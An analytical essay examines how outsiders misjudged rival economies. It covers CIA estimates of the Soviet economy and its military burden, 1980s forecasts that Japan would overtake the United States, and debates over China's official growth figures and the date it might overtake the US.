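In May 1976 the CIA raised its estimates of Soviet military spending from 29 billion roubles to 40–50 billion for 1970, and from 34 billion to 55–60 billion for 1975, all in 1970 prices. It also raised the share of output going to the military from about 6–8 per cent to 11–13 per cent. The rouble figure for 1975 rose by only about 60 to 75 per cent, although many writers call the revision a doubling.

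About 90 per cent of the increase came from better information on rouble prices and costs, rather than from the discovery of new weapons. Analysts multiply the number of tanks, aircraft and soldiers by what each costs, so if they learn that a tank costs 170,000 roubles instead of 100,000, their estimate of spending on tanks rises by 70 per cent even though the army is no larger. The CIA said its view of Soviet forces had not changed, and that its estimate of what they would cost to reproduce in dollars was about the same as before.

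The revision suggested that Soviet military industry was less efficient than the CIA had thought, a sign of weakness. But it also suggested that Soviet leaders were willing to sacrifice far more for their armed forces, which alarmed people who already thought Moscow wanted military superiority. Both conclusions were reasonable, and the revision did not show which mattered more.

| Estimate | Military share of Soviet output |
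|---|---|
| CIA before 1976 | 6–8% |
| CIA in 1976, for the years since 1970 | 11–13% |
| CIA's later series, for 1960–90 | 14–16% |
| CIA in 1986, with the cost of supporting allies and other related programmes | 16–18% |
| Irina Bystrova, a Russian historian, for the 1980s | About 25% |
| Robert Gates, head of CIA analysis in the early 1980s | 25–40% |

Gates said he based his own figure on instinct. The economic historian Mark Harrison found a Soviet archival document that implied a burden of about 24 per cent, but later concluded that it was probably a forgery.

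Critics who thought the Soviet economy was smaller usually thought its military burden was heavier, because the same forces would take a larger share of a smaller economy. If the Soviet economy was 55 per cent as large as the American one and the military took 15 per cent of it, the armed forces used resources equal to about 8 per cent of American output. Had the economy been only 30 per cent as large, the same forces would have taken about 27 per cent of it, close to Wolf's estimate of 25 per cent. The calculation is rough, since quality problems may have affected weapons as well.

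The CIA was also late to notice a slowdown in Soviet military spending. Until 1982 it kept reporting growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year. It then found that spending on new weapons had been flat since about 1976. Senior officials at the CIA and the Pentagon resisted the new figures, which appeared in 1983, during President Reagan's military build-up. The agency never published a later draft in which analysts suggested that Soviet planners had intended the slowdown.

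### The argument over intelligence failure

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator from New York, made the most influential attack on the CIA's estimates. In 1990 and 1991 he wrote that the CIA had overestimated the size and growth of the Soviet economy for decades, and that the United States had gone into debt arming against a country that was collapsing at home. He said the agency "kept reporting that the economy was soaring" and proposed abolishing the CIA.

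Moynihan's claim about growth was wrong. The CIA had reported the slowdown for more than 25 years, often in public, and Trachtenberg points out that newspapers regularly carried its findings. Moynihan said he had foreseen the crisis in a 1979 article, but the article's economic figures were similar to those the CIA was publishing at the time.

In 1991, a House intelligence committee asked a group of outside economists, chaired by James Millar of George Washington University, to review the CIA's work. The group found most of the agency's reports on Soviet growth "accurate, illuminating, and timely", and could not see how anyone had read them as describing a boom. It was much more critical of the rest, judging that the military estimates rested on slender evidence and questionable methods, that the dollar comparisons were misleading, and that the geometric means were meaningless.

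Moynihan had one important supporter in Stansfield Turner, who directed the CIA from 1977 to 1981. Turner wrote in 1991 that neither he nor his analysts had concluded that "eventually something had to give", although in 1979 he had told Congress that slow growth could squeeze Soviet resources "to the point where something has to give". Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, and Abram Shulsky, a former Pentagon official, argue that Turner's 1991 account was still right, because estimates of 2 per cent growth and a 12 per cent military burden did not suggest a crisis, whatever warnings came with them. Long accepts their criticism of the early burden estimates but thinks officials understood by the 1980s that the Soviet Union was struggling.

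Abraham Becker, a RAND economist who commented on Noren's paper, thought the agency's reputation had suffered for several reasons. Many readers took GNP as a measure of how well people lived, although it also counted tanks and unsold goods. The 1976 and 1983 revisions and the oil forecast looked to the public like repeated failures. Becker blamed William Casey, Reagan's first CIA director, for giving policymakers his own view of the Soviet Union, which sometimes differed from his analysts'. He also thought the analysts had paid too little attention to what Soviet émigrés told them.

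The agency damaged its own case in 1987, when its *World Factbook* put East German output per person above West German output. One analyst had converted East German output at a purchasing power parity rate, while another had used the market exchange rate for West Germany when the dollar was very strong. That same year, the CIA's statistical handbook used one method for both countries and found West German output per person 32 per cent higher.

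Predicting the end of the Soviet Union was a separate task from measuring its economy. In 1984 the CIA saw little chance that the slowdown would bring widespread unrest, significant liberalisation or a leadership with very different foreign policy aims by 1990, but all three happened. The 1985 National Intelligence Estimate said that economic troubles would not threaten Communist control over the next five years. Berkowitz and Richelson note that this period ended just before the collapse, but the estimate also extended the judgment to "the foreseeable future", which weakens their defence.

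The agency did better once Gorbachev's reforms were under way. In April 1989 it warned of a possible coup, and that September the Bush administration set up a secret group to plan for Gorbachev's fall, partly because of the CIA's warnings. Berkowitz and Richelson also accept that the agency had pursued "false precision" by trying to decide whether growth was 2 or 2.5 per cent, when the more useful message was that the Soviet system had no obvious way to recover.

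Many of the people who have judged this record had a part in it. MacEachin directed the CIA's Office of Soviet Analysis for much of the 1980s, and Marshall had argued from inside the government that the agency's estimates of the Soviet military burden were too low. The outside economists were less involved, and their conclusion seems the fairest. They found that the CIA was largely right about the direction of Soviet growth but much less reliable about the size of the economy and the cost of the armed forces.

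### Whether a smaller estimate would have changed American policy

Moynihan believed that a better estimate would have saved the United States much of the cost of its military build-up. Whether he was right depends on which figures officials used when they asked for money. Successive administrations relied heavily on the CIA's dollar comparisons of military spending. In early 1975 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told Congress that the Soviet Union was spending more than the United States in most major categories. William Kaufmann, a Pentagon consultant, said that from 1973 or 1974 he used the CIA's estimates to argue for a larger defence budget.

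Analysts compared Soviet and American military programmes by working out what Soviet forces would cost at American prices, so a smaller estimate of Soviet GNP would not have changed the result. Using roubles would have made more difference, since Soviet programmes for 1973–87 were 21 per cent larger than American ones in dollars but only 7 per cent larger in roubles. The comparison also left out allies. With them included, NATO's programmes cost 15 per cent more than the Warsaw Pact's between 1976 and 1986.

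Gates distrusted the dollar figures and tried to stop producing them in the early 1980s, but the Pentagon and Congress insisted on them. Demand fell later in the decade, when Soviet spending was declining and the comparison no longer supported a larger American budget.

Noren and his co-author Noel Firth believe that the CIA's work held US military spending down, though this is as hard to prove as Moynihan's argument. Other analysts claimed that Soviet military spending was growing by more than 10 per cent a year, and more people might have believed them without the agency's lower figures.

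Someone who believed that the Soviet economy was weak could support more military spending for that reason. In his 1979 article, Moynihan compared the Soviet Union to Austria-Hungary in 1914 and argued that, as a declining power, it might act while it still could, perhaps by seizing the Persian Gulf oilfields. German leaders had reasoned in much the same way about their own prospects before the First World War.

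Reagan's advisers saw Soviet weakness as an opportunity. In August 1982 his national security adviser, William Clark, told him that denying the Soviet Union Western credit and technology would press its leaders to move resources out of arms production. Two months earlier Reagan had extended sanctions on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe, although CIA analysts had told officials that the Soviet Union could make its gas deliveries anyway. In 1985 Reagan called the Soviet economy a "basket case" in his diary. A lower estimate of Soviet output would probably have encouraged him to keep up the pressure.

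The clearest response to an overestimate came earlier, when fear of fast Soviet growth helped Kennedy argue for faster growth at home, and it did little harm. The American economy grew by 5.7 per cent a year in the four years after he took office, compared with 2.8 per cent in Eisenhower's second term, though Kennedy's policies were only part of the reason.

### What Soviet leaders knew

Soviet leaders had better access to their economy than the CIA did, but their own officials sent them inflated reports. Some historians have concluded that the leaders did not understand how badly the economy was doing until the 1980s, though Trachtenberg disagrees. In 1965 the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, said publicly that productivity growth had slowed and that the old methods of management no longer suited a modern economy. Leonid Brezhnev discussed the economy's problems at length with the Central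 Committee in 1972 and 1973. Yuri Andropov, who led the country from 1982 to 1984, considered the CIA's figures more reliable than his own government's.

Explanations of the end of the Cold War depend partly on when and how fully Soviet leaders recognised the decline. Wohlforth and his co-authors Stephen Brooks and Randall Schweller argue that Gorbachev scaled back Soviet commitments abroad in the late 1980s mainly because the Soviet Union was losing economic strength. They date the sharp downturn to the mid-1970s. Leaders needed several years to recognise it as a trend, which would explain why policy changed only in the 1980s.

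The historian Mark Kramer objected that Politburo records from 1980 were already full of worry about Soviet power. Yet he thought neither Brezhnev nor Andropov nor their successor, Konstantin Chernenko, would have considered Gorbachev's reforms. If leaders with the same information chose different policies, their beliefs must have mattered as well as their resources.

Trachtenberg (2014), in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, argues that the Soviet retreat had begun before Gorbachev. In December 1981, as the Polish government struggled to control Solidarity, the main opposition movement, Andropov told the Politburo that the Soviet Union would not send troops "even if Poland falls under the control of Solidarity". He feared Western economic sanctions and said that Soviet leaders had to think first of their own country. Kramer regarded the remark as an anomaly, but Trachtenberg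 notes that nobody at the meeting contradicted it.

The Polish government declared martial law three days later, so Soviet leaders never had to decide whether they would really let Poland go. If Trachtenberg is right that they had known about the economic problem since the 1960s, that knowledge alone cannot explain why they gave up Eastern Europe only in 1989. They greatly expanded their missile force in the late 1960s, when they already knew productivity growth was slowing. Gorbachev let military spending grow faster for his first three years in office and only then began to cut it.

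## Forecasts of Japanese economic dominance

As Gorbachev scaled back Soviet commitments abroad, many American writers came to see Japan as their country's main rival. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, *Our Cold Peace With Japan*, called Japan "America's new Soviet Union". Japan published detailed national accounts and foreign economists could visit its factories, so nobody had to infer its output from limited evidence. The forecasts of Japanese dominance were still badly wrong. At market exchange rates, Japan's economy fell from about 72 per cent of the size of America's in 1995 to about 14 per cent now.

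### What the forecasters claimed

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, made the boldest prediction. In *The Emerging Japanese Superstate* (1970), he wrote that Japan might well have the world's largest gross national product late in the twentieth century or early in the twenty-first, according to a report at the time (NZPA-Reuter, *Japan foreseen as No. 1 Power*). Aliber's *Japan* (2002) says Kahn forecast growth of 9 per cent a year until 2000 and an economy nearly 16 times its 1970 size. Thirty years of growth at that rate would make it about 13 times as large. Japan's economy actually grew a little under threefold. Kahn also expected Japanese attitudes to nuclear weapons to change in the 1970s, but Japan ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1976.

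The Harvard sociologist Ezra Vogel published *Japan as Number One: Lessons for America* in 1979. *Japan's Past and the U.S. Future* (Stancil, 2010) credits him with predicting that Japan would become the world's leading economy. Asia Sentinel's *Can Japan Return to No. 1?* denies that the book made this forecast, and the book's subtitle fits this reading better. Vogel mainly wanted Americans to learn from Japan's schools, labour relations and civil service.

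In *Challenge from Japan*, Vogel (1980) agreed with economists who expected Japan to grow two or three times as fast as the United States over the next several years. Japan grew by 4.4 per cent a year in the 1980s and the United States by about 3 per cent, a much smaller gap than he expected. In *Pax Nipponica?* (1985), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, Vogel thought future historians might decide that Japan had become the dominant economic power in the mid-1980s. He was judging by exports and foreign lending, in which Japan led, and not by total output.

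Clyde Prestowitz, a former trade negotiator in the Reagan administration, was one of the writers whom a *Business Week* journalist named the "revisionists". They argued that Japanese officials, banks and companies worked together to capture one industry after another, and that free-market economies could not compete. In *Trading Places* (1988), Prestowitz called Japan an "automatic wealth machine" and wrote that by 1987 the United States led only in military power. He did not predict when Japan would overtake the United States. The Cato Institute, which favours free markets, collected the revisionists' claims in a hostile review in 1998. The review quotes the Dutch journalist Karel van Wolferen, who in 1989, months before Japanese share prices began to fall, dismissed warnings of a financial crash because Japanese officials had so much control over the economy.

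In *Head to Head* (1992), the MIT economist Lester Thurow predicted a three-way economic contest and gave Europe the best chance of winning. He is still often listed among people who expected Japan to win.

In *The Coming War with Japan* (1991), George Friedman and Meredith LeBard forecast a war between Japan and the United States. According to The New York Review of Books, they argued that the two countries' alliance had set aside the conflicting interests behind the Pacific War without resolving them. They expected that, without a common Soviet enemy, Japan would again try to secure its own access to raw materials and the sea lanes used to ship them.

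The CIA paid for an equally alarming document. Pacific Forum's *Japan 2000* traces it to a weekend conference at the Rochester Institute of Technology in October 1990. Andrew Dougherty, a former Air Force colonel who worked for the institute's president, wrote the draft, which reached the press the following year. As Paul Horvitz reported in the *International Herald Tribune* (1991), it warned that Japan would dominate the world economically unless the West challenged it, and that the United States might become unable to wage war without Japanese money and consent. Robert McFarlane, a former national security adviser who had joined the discussions, asked Dougherty to remove his name. A CIA spokesman said the report was "not a CIA document", and nobody formally published it. The agency's own speculative essay, *East Asia's Economic Potential for the 1990s*, was much less alarming. It predicted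 that a more independent Japan would lead a large East Asian bloc and that the United States would have "somewhat less influence" over the world economy.

The journalist Eamonn Fingleton published the last prominent forecast in 1995, after Japan's boom had ended. His book *Blindside* argued that Japan was still on track to overtake the United States by 2000. He thought Japan's exporters were safe from the trouble in its banks. Kirkus Reviews called his case overstated, while the Los Angeles Times (1995) welcomed the book as a corrective to American gloating but said it sometimes went too far.

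### The sceptics

Other writers had doubted the forecasts from early on. Harold Hinton's *The New Balance in Asia* questioned in the 1970s whether Japan would be the "superstate of the twenty-first century". Bill Emmott, a journalist at *The Economist*, argued in *The Sun Also Sets* (1989) that an ageing population and higher consumption would erode Japan's surpluses. Japan Today's *'Japan as Number One' author Vogel still upbeat on country's future* mentions a less successful book, Jon Woronoff's *Japan as (Anything but) Number One* (1991).

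In *A Faltering Japanese Economy Frustrates Global Recovery*, written for the US Army War College, Rosenberger (1992) told American officials that their view of Japan was mistaken. He quoted an official international forecast of 2.4 per cent growth for 1992 and a forecast of less than 2 per cent from a British bank, which thought growth might fall below 1 per cent if the United States went back into recession. The American economy kept recovering, but Japan still grew by only 0.8 per cent, so even a writer trying to correct the optimists had not found a low enough forecast.

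The economist Paul Krugman calculated in *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994) that Japan's total output would have passed America's by 1998 at the growth rates of 1963–73, but not until 2047 at the rates of 1973–92. He added that Japan would probably grow more slowly still, so it might never catch up even in output per person. The dates textbooks gave for the Soviet economy to overtake America's had moved later in the same way.

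The date of 2047 itself depended on which figures were extrapolated. Krugman put Japan's output at 27 per cent of America's in 1973 and 42 per cent in 1992. If that share had kept rising at the same percentage rate, Japan would have caught up in about 2029. That is 18 years earlier than the date based on growth rates, although both calculations covered the same economies and period.

### How much of the rise was the yen

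Market exchange rates made Japan's progress look much faster than it was. The shares in this table are approximate, and revisions to national accounts can move them by a percentage point or two.

| Year | Yen per dollar (average) | Japan's output as a share of America's, market rate | Japan's share at PPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 227 | 39% | 37% |
| 1985 | 239 | 33% | 38% |
| 1990 | 145 | 53% | 41% |
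| 1995 | 94 | 72% | 39% |
| 2025 | 150 | 14% | 22% |

Other sources give similar figures. Krugman gives 42 per cent for 1992, apparently at purchasing power parity, and Nautilus Institute's *Japan* (1997) gives 70 per cent for 1995 at market exchange rates.

Between 1985 and 1995, Japan's share rose by 39 percentage points at the market rate but by only about one point at PPP. Had the yen stayed at its 1985 rate, the 1995 share would have been 72 × 94/239, or 28 per cent, lower than in 1985. That figure slightly understates Japan's share, because American prices rose faster over the decade and some rise in the yen would have been normal. PPP adjusts for the difference in inflation, and by that measure almost all of the apparent gain still came from the currency.

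In the Plaza Accord of September 1985, the United States persuaded Japan and three European countries to help lower the dollar, mainly to make American exports cheaper. The dollar's fall also raised the dollar value of Japanese output. Japanese companies were better able to buy foreign assets, and their purchase of Rockefeller Center in New York alarmed many Americans. But the stronger yen did not mean that Japan was producing twice as much.

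Fingleton's forecast depended mostly on the yen rising further. In *Fingleton's 1995 rebuttal of the "basket case Japan" story*, an account on his own website, he explains that he had expected the dollar to fall to about 65 yen. At that rate, Japan's output in 1995 would already have been about 104 per cent of America's. The dollar instead averaged about 108 yen in 2000. Even at 65 yen, Japan's output that year would have been only about 80 per cent of America's, because the American economy had grown by a third in money terms since 1995 and the Japanese economy had hardly grown.

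Fingleton maintains that the book was right about what mattered, because Japan's current account surplus nearly quadrupled between 1989 and 2007 and its firms came to dominate advanced materials and components. Japanese firms do hold some valuable positions in those industries. But a current account surplus means that a country saves more than it invests at home, which can happen because its companies see little reason to invest there.

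### Why Japan slowed down

Economists agree on most of the causes but disagree about their weight.

A poorer country can grow fast by adopting methods that richer countries have already developed, but this catch-up growth slows as the country has less left to copy. Stancil estimates that Japan's productivity growth fell from 6.5 per cent a year in the 1960s to 1.4 per cent in the 1970s, long before the financial crisis. Investment fell from 35 per cent of output around 1970 to 27 per cent in 1985. He thinks Japan had largely caught up by 1975, when its output per person passed 70 per cent of the American level at purchasing power parity. Krugman's figure for 1973 was only 55 per cent, so the two would probably date the end of catch-up differently.

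Stancil also extrapolated the 1960–83 slowdown in growth to 2003–07 and got 2.1 per cent a year, exactly the actual rate. He concludes that the crisis left Japan about 10 per cent poorer than it would have been but did not reduce its long-run growth. However, he chose the curve after he knew the actual rate, and other curves fitted to the same years would have given different results.

**The land and share bubble.** When the yen rose after 1985, the Bank of Japan cut interest rates to protect exporters. Companies and investors borrowed heavily, and land and share prices soared. According to Rosenberger, business investment accounted for two-thirds of Japan's growth between late 1986 and early 1991. The boom hid the slowdown while forecasts of dominance were most popular. The bank then raised its main rate five times between May 1989 and August 1990. By 1998 share prices had fallen 60 per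 cent from their peak, and some property had lost as much as 80 per cent of its value.

Japan was slow to deal with its banks' bad loans. Many borrowers had pledged land as security, so the crash left banks with loans that could not be repaid. The banks were also weak because about half their capital consisted of unrealised gains on shares. Rosenberger warned in January 1992 that lax disclosure rules made it impossible to tell how large the losses were. Late in 1997 the finance ministry put problem loans at 76.7 trillion yen, or 15 per cent of national output, and Stancil dates the banks' recovery to 1999. Yoshimori and Green (2016), in *What Happened to "Japan as Number One"?*, describe how banks lent failing companies new money to repay old debts. These "zombie companies" kept workers and customers that newer firms could have used. If Yoshimori and Green are right, the crisis reduced productivity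 growth for years, which is hard to reconcile with Stancil's account.

Japan's population aged 15 to 64 peaked at about 87 million in 1995 and has since fallen to about 74 million, while the American working-age population has grown by about a quarter, partly through immigration. Japan had half as many people of working age as the United States in 1995 and has about a third as many now. If output per working-age person had grown equally fast in both countries, this change alone would have reduced Japan's output at purchasing power parity from 39 to about 26 per cent of America's. The actual proportion is 22 per cent, so on these rough figures demography explains about 13 of the 17 percentage points that Japan lost.

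**Low productivity outside export industry.** Foreigners mostly saw Japan's export manufacturers, through their cars, cameras and machine tools or on tours of Toyota's factories. These manufacturers were far more productive than the rest of the economy. In 2000 the McKinsey Global Institute estimated that they were 20 per cent more productive than their American counterparts but employed only about a tenth of Japanese workers. Domestic businesses, including shops, construction and food processing, were at 63 per cent of the American level, which brought the weighted average down to 69 per cent. Charles Wolf, the RAND economist who had also questioned the CIA's Soviet figures, blamed protection and heavy regulation for shielding these businesses from competition in *Japan's Comfortable Stagnation* (Hoover Institution, 2002).

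**The American revival.** American labour productivity growth rose from about 1.5 per cent a year between 1973 and 1995 to about 3 per cent a year between 1995 and 2004, as businesses bought computers and learned to use them. The revisionists had expected Japan to dominate high technology, but American companies led in software, microprocessors and the internet. Prestowitz had said the Americans were not even competing in high-definition television, but American firms developed a digital system while Japan backed an analogue one. Japanese commentators had made the same mistake, and The Japan Times recalls experts of the late 1980s who were sure American industry could recover only by copying Japanese management.

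### What a forecaster could have known in 1989

Demography was the easiest part of Japan's future to foresee. In 1989, everyone who would turn 20 before 2009 was already alive, and annual births had fallen to 1.25 million from about 2.1 million in 1973. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that a committee studying the year 2010 for the Japanese government expected growth to fall as the population aged.

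The end of catch-up growth had also been visible in the statistics for more than a decade, but Krugman found it "oddly absent" from most writing about Japan. A forecaster who used only these two facts would have had good reason to predict that Japan's output, as a share of America's, would level off at around 40 per cent and then decline.

Nobody could have known how long Japanese regulators would take to deal with the banks, or that American productivity growth would double. The bubble was partly foreseeable. Fingleton himself had warned in 1987 that Japanese banks were shaky, so an informed observer could see the danger, though not when prices would fall or how far. The exchange rate was the least predictable of all, which is a good reason not to use it to forecast when one economy will overtake another.

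Some mainstream economists made a more modest forecast. Equitable Growth's *The United States Economy Today in the Transpacific Mirror* (2014) describes a common view that Japan had too few people to become the leading economic power but would close the 30 per cent gap with the United States in output per person. That forecast also failed, and Japan's output per person is now about 60 per cent of the American level at purchasing power parity.

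### Output per working-age adult

The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Gustavo Ventura and Wen Yao argue in *The Wealth of Working Nations* (2023) that Japan's economy performed much better than its reputation suggests. They divide output by the number of working-age adults instead of the whole population. Japan grew by 31.9 per cent on this measure between 1998 and 2019, slightly more than the United States at 29.5 per cent. Many other rich countries grew at about the same pace. They conclude that a standard growth model can explain Japan's slow total growth by its ageing population, without assuming any failure peculiar to Japan.

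Starting in 1998 makes Japan look better, because the worst of the slump that followed the crash was over by then. A column in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *What happened to Japan?* (2023), also adjusts for demography and finds that real income rose by 45 per cent in Japan and by more in the United States. The measure also includes the output of people over 64 but leaves them out of the population count, and about a quarter of Japanese people over 64 have jobs.

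These objections do not show that Japan stopped growing. But the forecasts of the 1980s depended on Japan continuing to grow faster than the United States, not just keeping pace per worker. Total output also matters more to a state's power than output per worker, since a government taxes and recruits from the whole economy. Ageing explains why Japan's total output fell behind, but the lag still limited Japan's power.

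### The American response

The United States responded to Japan's rise with trade policy. In 1981 it got Japan to limit car exports. In a 1986 semiconductor agreement, Japan promised to stop selling chips below cost and accepted a 20 per cent target for foreign firms' share of its chip market. The next year President Reagan decided that Japan was not complying and imposed 100 per cent tariffs on about $300 million of its exports. A 1988 trade act required the government to name the countries with the worst barriers, and Japan was on the first list. In 1995 the Clinton administration threatened similar tariffs on Japanese luxury cars.

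The US government also subsidised Sematech, a research consortium that fourteen American chip companies formed in 1987 to improve manufacturing. The Pentagon contributed about $100 million a year until 1996. American firms regained the largest share of the world chip market in 1993. Sematech may have helped, but Intel's success with microprocessors and South Korean competition in memory chips probably mattered more. The Cato Institute counts Sematech among a few "relatively small projects" and notes that Congress rejected most of the larger industrial policy that the revisionists wanted.

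The public was more alarmed than these measures suggest. In a Harris poll for *Business Week* in 1989, about two-thirds of Americans considered Japan's economy a greater threat to their country than Soviet military power.

Yet the United States made no attempt to balance Japan militarily. It kept tens of thousands of troops there, and for years it had pressed Japan to spend more on defence. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Predicting Economic Booms in Japan and China* notes that Japan, unlike China, relied on American security guarantees. The British Joint Intelligence Committee's assessment *Japan* (1988) predicted that the country would prefer to stay under American protection. The nearest thing to military rivalry was a dispute in 1989 over the FS-X, a fighter the two countries planned to develop together, and even then the American concern was commercial. Members of Congress feared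 that Japan would use the technology to build an aircraft industry that could compete with Boeing, and the Bush administration renegotiated the deal to protect some of it. Overestimating Japan's growth did not lead to an arms race, which suggests that governments consider who the rising power is as well as how fast it is growing.

### Trade losses or forecasts

American trade pressure on Japan predated the forecasts of Japanese dominance. Washington negotiated limits on Japanese cotton textiles in 1957, steel in 1969 and colour televisions in 1977, each time when an American industry was already losing sales. In 1984, when Japan's trade surplus with the United States nearly doubled to about $36 billion, most sections of American industry were complaining about Japanese practices, according to The New York Review of Books. The yen was weak then, and Japan's output at market exchange rates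 was smaller relative to America's than in 1980. President George H. W. Bush took 21 business leaders to Tokyo in January 1992, during a weak recovery and after General Motors had announced deep job cuts. In Rosenberger's view, Japan was an easy scapegoat on that occasion.

Forecasts seem to have mattered more in the arguments about high technology. Supporters of Sematech pointed to lost chip sales, but they also feared that the Pentagon would come to depend on Japanese suppliers. *U.S. Must Change '50s Thinking on Japan*, a 1988 piece in the Los Angeles Times, supported that year's trade bill, arguing partly that America would otherwise become "a far poorer nation". The demand for market-share targets also drew on the revisionists' claim that Japan would never open up under ordinary trade rules.

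The American trade deficit with Japan grew from about $59 billion in 1995 to more than $80 billion in 2000, yet American pressure on Japan faded. By then few people still believed that Japan would overtake the United States, which suggests that the forecasts, and not the deficit alone, had driven American policy. But the pressure may also have faded because American unemployment fell from 7.5 per cent in 1992 to 4 per cent in 2000, which made it easier for workers who lost jobs to imports to find others, and because the new World Trade Organization made it harder to threaten Japan with tariffs that broke its rules.

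## China's economy and the date it overtakes the United States

China's economy overtook America's at purchasing power parity (PPP) about a decade ago, while Japan's was never much more than two-fifths the size of America's on that measure. World Bank figures in NationStat's *GDP, PPP (current international $)* put Chinese output at $38.19 trillion in 2024, 31 per cent more than America's $29.18 trillion. At market exchange rates, China's economy is still about a third smaller than America's. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast output of $21.55 trillion for China that year and $32.64 trillion for the United States, according to Minfin's *Світова економіка перевищить $128 трлн* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

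### China's share of dollar output since 2021

The gap at market exchange rates narrowed quickly until 2021 and then widened. The table uses the IMF's October 2026 figures.

| Year | China | United States | China as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $15.0 trillion | $21.4 trillion | 70% |
| 2021 | $18.2 trillion | $23.7 trillion | 77% |
| 2023 | $18.4 trillion | $27.8 trillion | 66% |
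| 2025 | $19.6 trillion | $30.9 trillion | 64% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $21.5 trillion | $32.6 trillion | 66% |
| 2031 (forecast) | $28.6 trillion | $40.0 trillion | 71% |

China's share of world output also fell, from about 18.5 per cent in 2021 to 16.5 per cent in 2025 (Emont 2026, *Beijing’s Big Problem*).

On official figures, China's output fell relative to America's only because of prices and the exchange rate. Between 2021 and 2025 the volume of goods and services grew by about 20 per cent in China and 11 per cent in the United States, which alone would have raised China's output from 77 to about 83 per cent of America's. But American prices rose by about 17 per cent while the general level of Chinese prices hardly changed, and the yuan lost about 10 per cent of its value against the dollar. The difference in inflation mattered more than the currency, since China's share would have fallen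 to about 71 per cent even at the 2021 exchange rate. The weaker yuan made China's setback look worse, much as the yen had made Japan's rise look faster than it was.

Yicai Global's *Have We Seen “Peak China”?* removes the effects of changing prices and exchange rates by valuing every year's output at 2015 levels of both. By that method, the American and euro-area shares of the world economy are declining, rather than China's. China's share did peak in 2020, which the article attributes to the pandemic hitting other countries harder that year.

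Much of the small recovery in 2026 is also due to the exchange rate. In April the IMF expected Chinese output of $20.85 trillion for the year, or 64.4 per cent of America's, according to Pink's *Zašto Kina više ne sustiže Ameriku?* (2026), a Serbian report. By October the IMF had raised the dollar figure by about $0.7 trillion, although its forecast of Chinese growth had barely changed.

### Tests of the official growth figures

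This division between volume and prices depends on the accuracy of China's official growth rate. Local officials' careers have long depended partly on meeting growth targets, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. In 2007 Li Keqiang, who then led the Communist Party in Liaoning province and later became premier, told the American ambassador that provincial output figures were "man-made". He preferred to watch electricity use, rail freight and bank loans.

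Wei Chen, Xilu Chen, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song checked the local accounts against tax records in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (2019). The provinces' figures add up to more than the national total, and since the mid-2000s the National Bureau of Statistics has lowered the sum by an average of about 5 per cent of national output. The economists used value-added tax records to re-estimate the output of industry, construction and trade, because local governments cannot easily fake the tax paid on sales. They found that the bureau's corrections were roughly right until 2007–08 and too small afterwards. They estimated that growth from 2008 to 2016 was about 1.7 percentage points a year below the official rate, which would make the economy in 2016 about 12 per cent smaller than officially reported.

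Tax receipts also change when the government enforces the law more strictly or alters the tax, as it did several times in those years. They provide little information about untaxed services. The bureau has since taken over calculating provincial output, so the study cannot show how large the error is now.

*Are Chinese Growth and Inflation Too Smooth?* (2016), by Emi Nakamura, Jón Steinsson and Miao Liu, uses household budgets to check China's official figures. As families grow richer, they spend a smaller share of their money on necessities such as grain. If families spend a larger share on grain than families with the same official real income did in an earlier year, they are probably poorer than the official price index implies. On this evidence, the official figures understated growth in the late 1990s and overstated it in the 2000s, when inflation was higher than reported. The method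 covers only consumption by urban households, so it leaves out the investment and exports behind much of China's growth. It also assumes that tastes did not change.

Two other studies used satellite images of lights at night and reached opposite conclusions. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez compared lights with reported growth in 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies did. He estimated that autocracies exaggerate their growth by about 35 per cent, so a reported rate of 6 per cent would mean a true rate of about 4.4. This is an average across autocracies, so it doesn't show whether China exaggerates more or less than the others.

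In *China's GDP Growth May Be Understated* (2017), Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin used lights to decide how much weight to give indicators such as Li's three, then estimated growth from the weighted indicators. They found no sign of the collapse that many investors suspected in late 2015, and their estimates were consistent with growth above the official rate. Their method cannot show whether the indicators kept the same relation to output as the economy changed. Bank lending, for instance, can rise quickly because companies are borrowing to repay old debts. For the years when the studies overlap, the tax records seem the better evidence because they measure firms' sales more directly.

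The largest recent doubts come from Rhodium Group, an American research firm, which adds up spending by households, companies and government.

| Year | Official growth, as first reported | Rhodium Group |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5.2% | About 1.5% |
| 2024 | 5.0% | 2.4–2.8% |
| 2025 | 5.0% | 2.5–3.0% |

Rhodium argues mainly that construction collapsed after 2021 and nothing else grew fast enough to replace it. The consultancy Capital Economics also estimates that the economy grew much more slowly than the reported 5 per cent in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, according to Minfin, investment in property development fell by more than 20 per cent, while official growth was 4.6 per cent. But high-technology manufacturing grew by 14.3 per cent over the same period, so thriving industries may offset more of the loss than Rhodium allows. Rhodium's estimates also depend on official data for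 each kind of spending and on its own judgment about which figures to believe, so they are not an independent measurement.

If officials report too little inflation, they overstate growth in volume but not the size of the economy in yuan or dollars. Chen and his colleagues found a more serious error, in the value of output itself. Official figures can also be too low. Daniel Rosen, a founder of Rhodium, and Beibei Bao argued in *Broken Abacus?* (2015) that China's output in 2008 was more than 10 per cent larger than reported, mainly because the official figures undercounted services and housing.

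### Forecasts of the overtaking date

Forecasters at Goldman Sachs, the Japan Center for Economic Research (JCER) and the Centre for Economics and Business Research (Cebr), a London consultancy, have all changed the date when they expect China's economy to overtake that of the United States, measured at market exchange rates.

| Forecast published | Goldman Sachs | JCER | Cebr |
|---|---|---|---|
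| 2003 | About 2040 | – | – |
| 2009 | 2027 | – | – |
| 2019 | – | – | 2033 |
| 2020 | – | 2028 or 2029 | 2028 |
| 2021 | – | 2033 | 2030 |
| 2022 | About 2035 | Not in the next few decades | 2036 |
| 2023 | – | – | 2037 |
| 2024 | – | – | 2057 |
| 2025 | – | – | 2045 |

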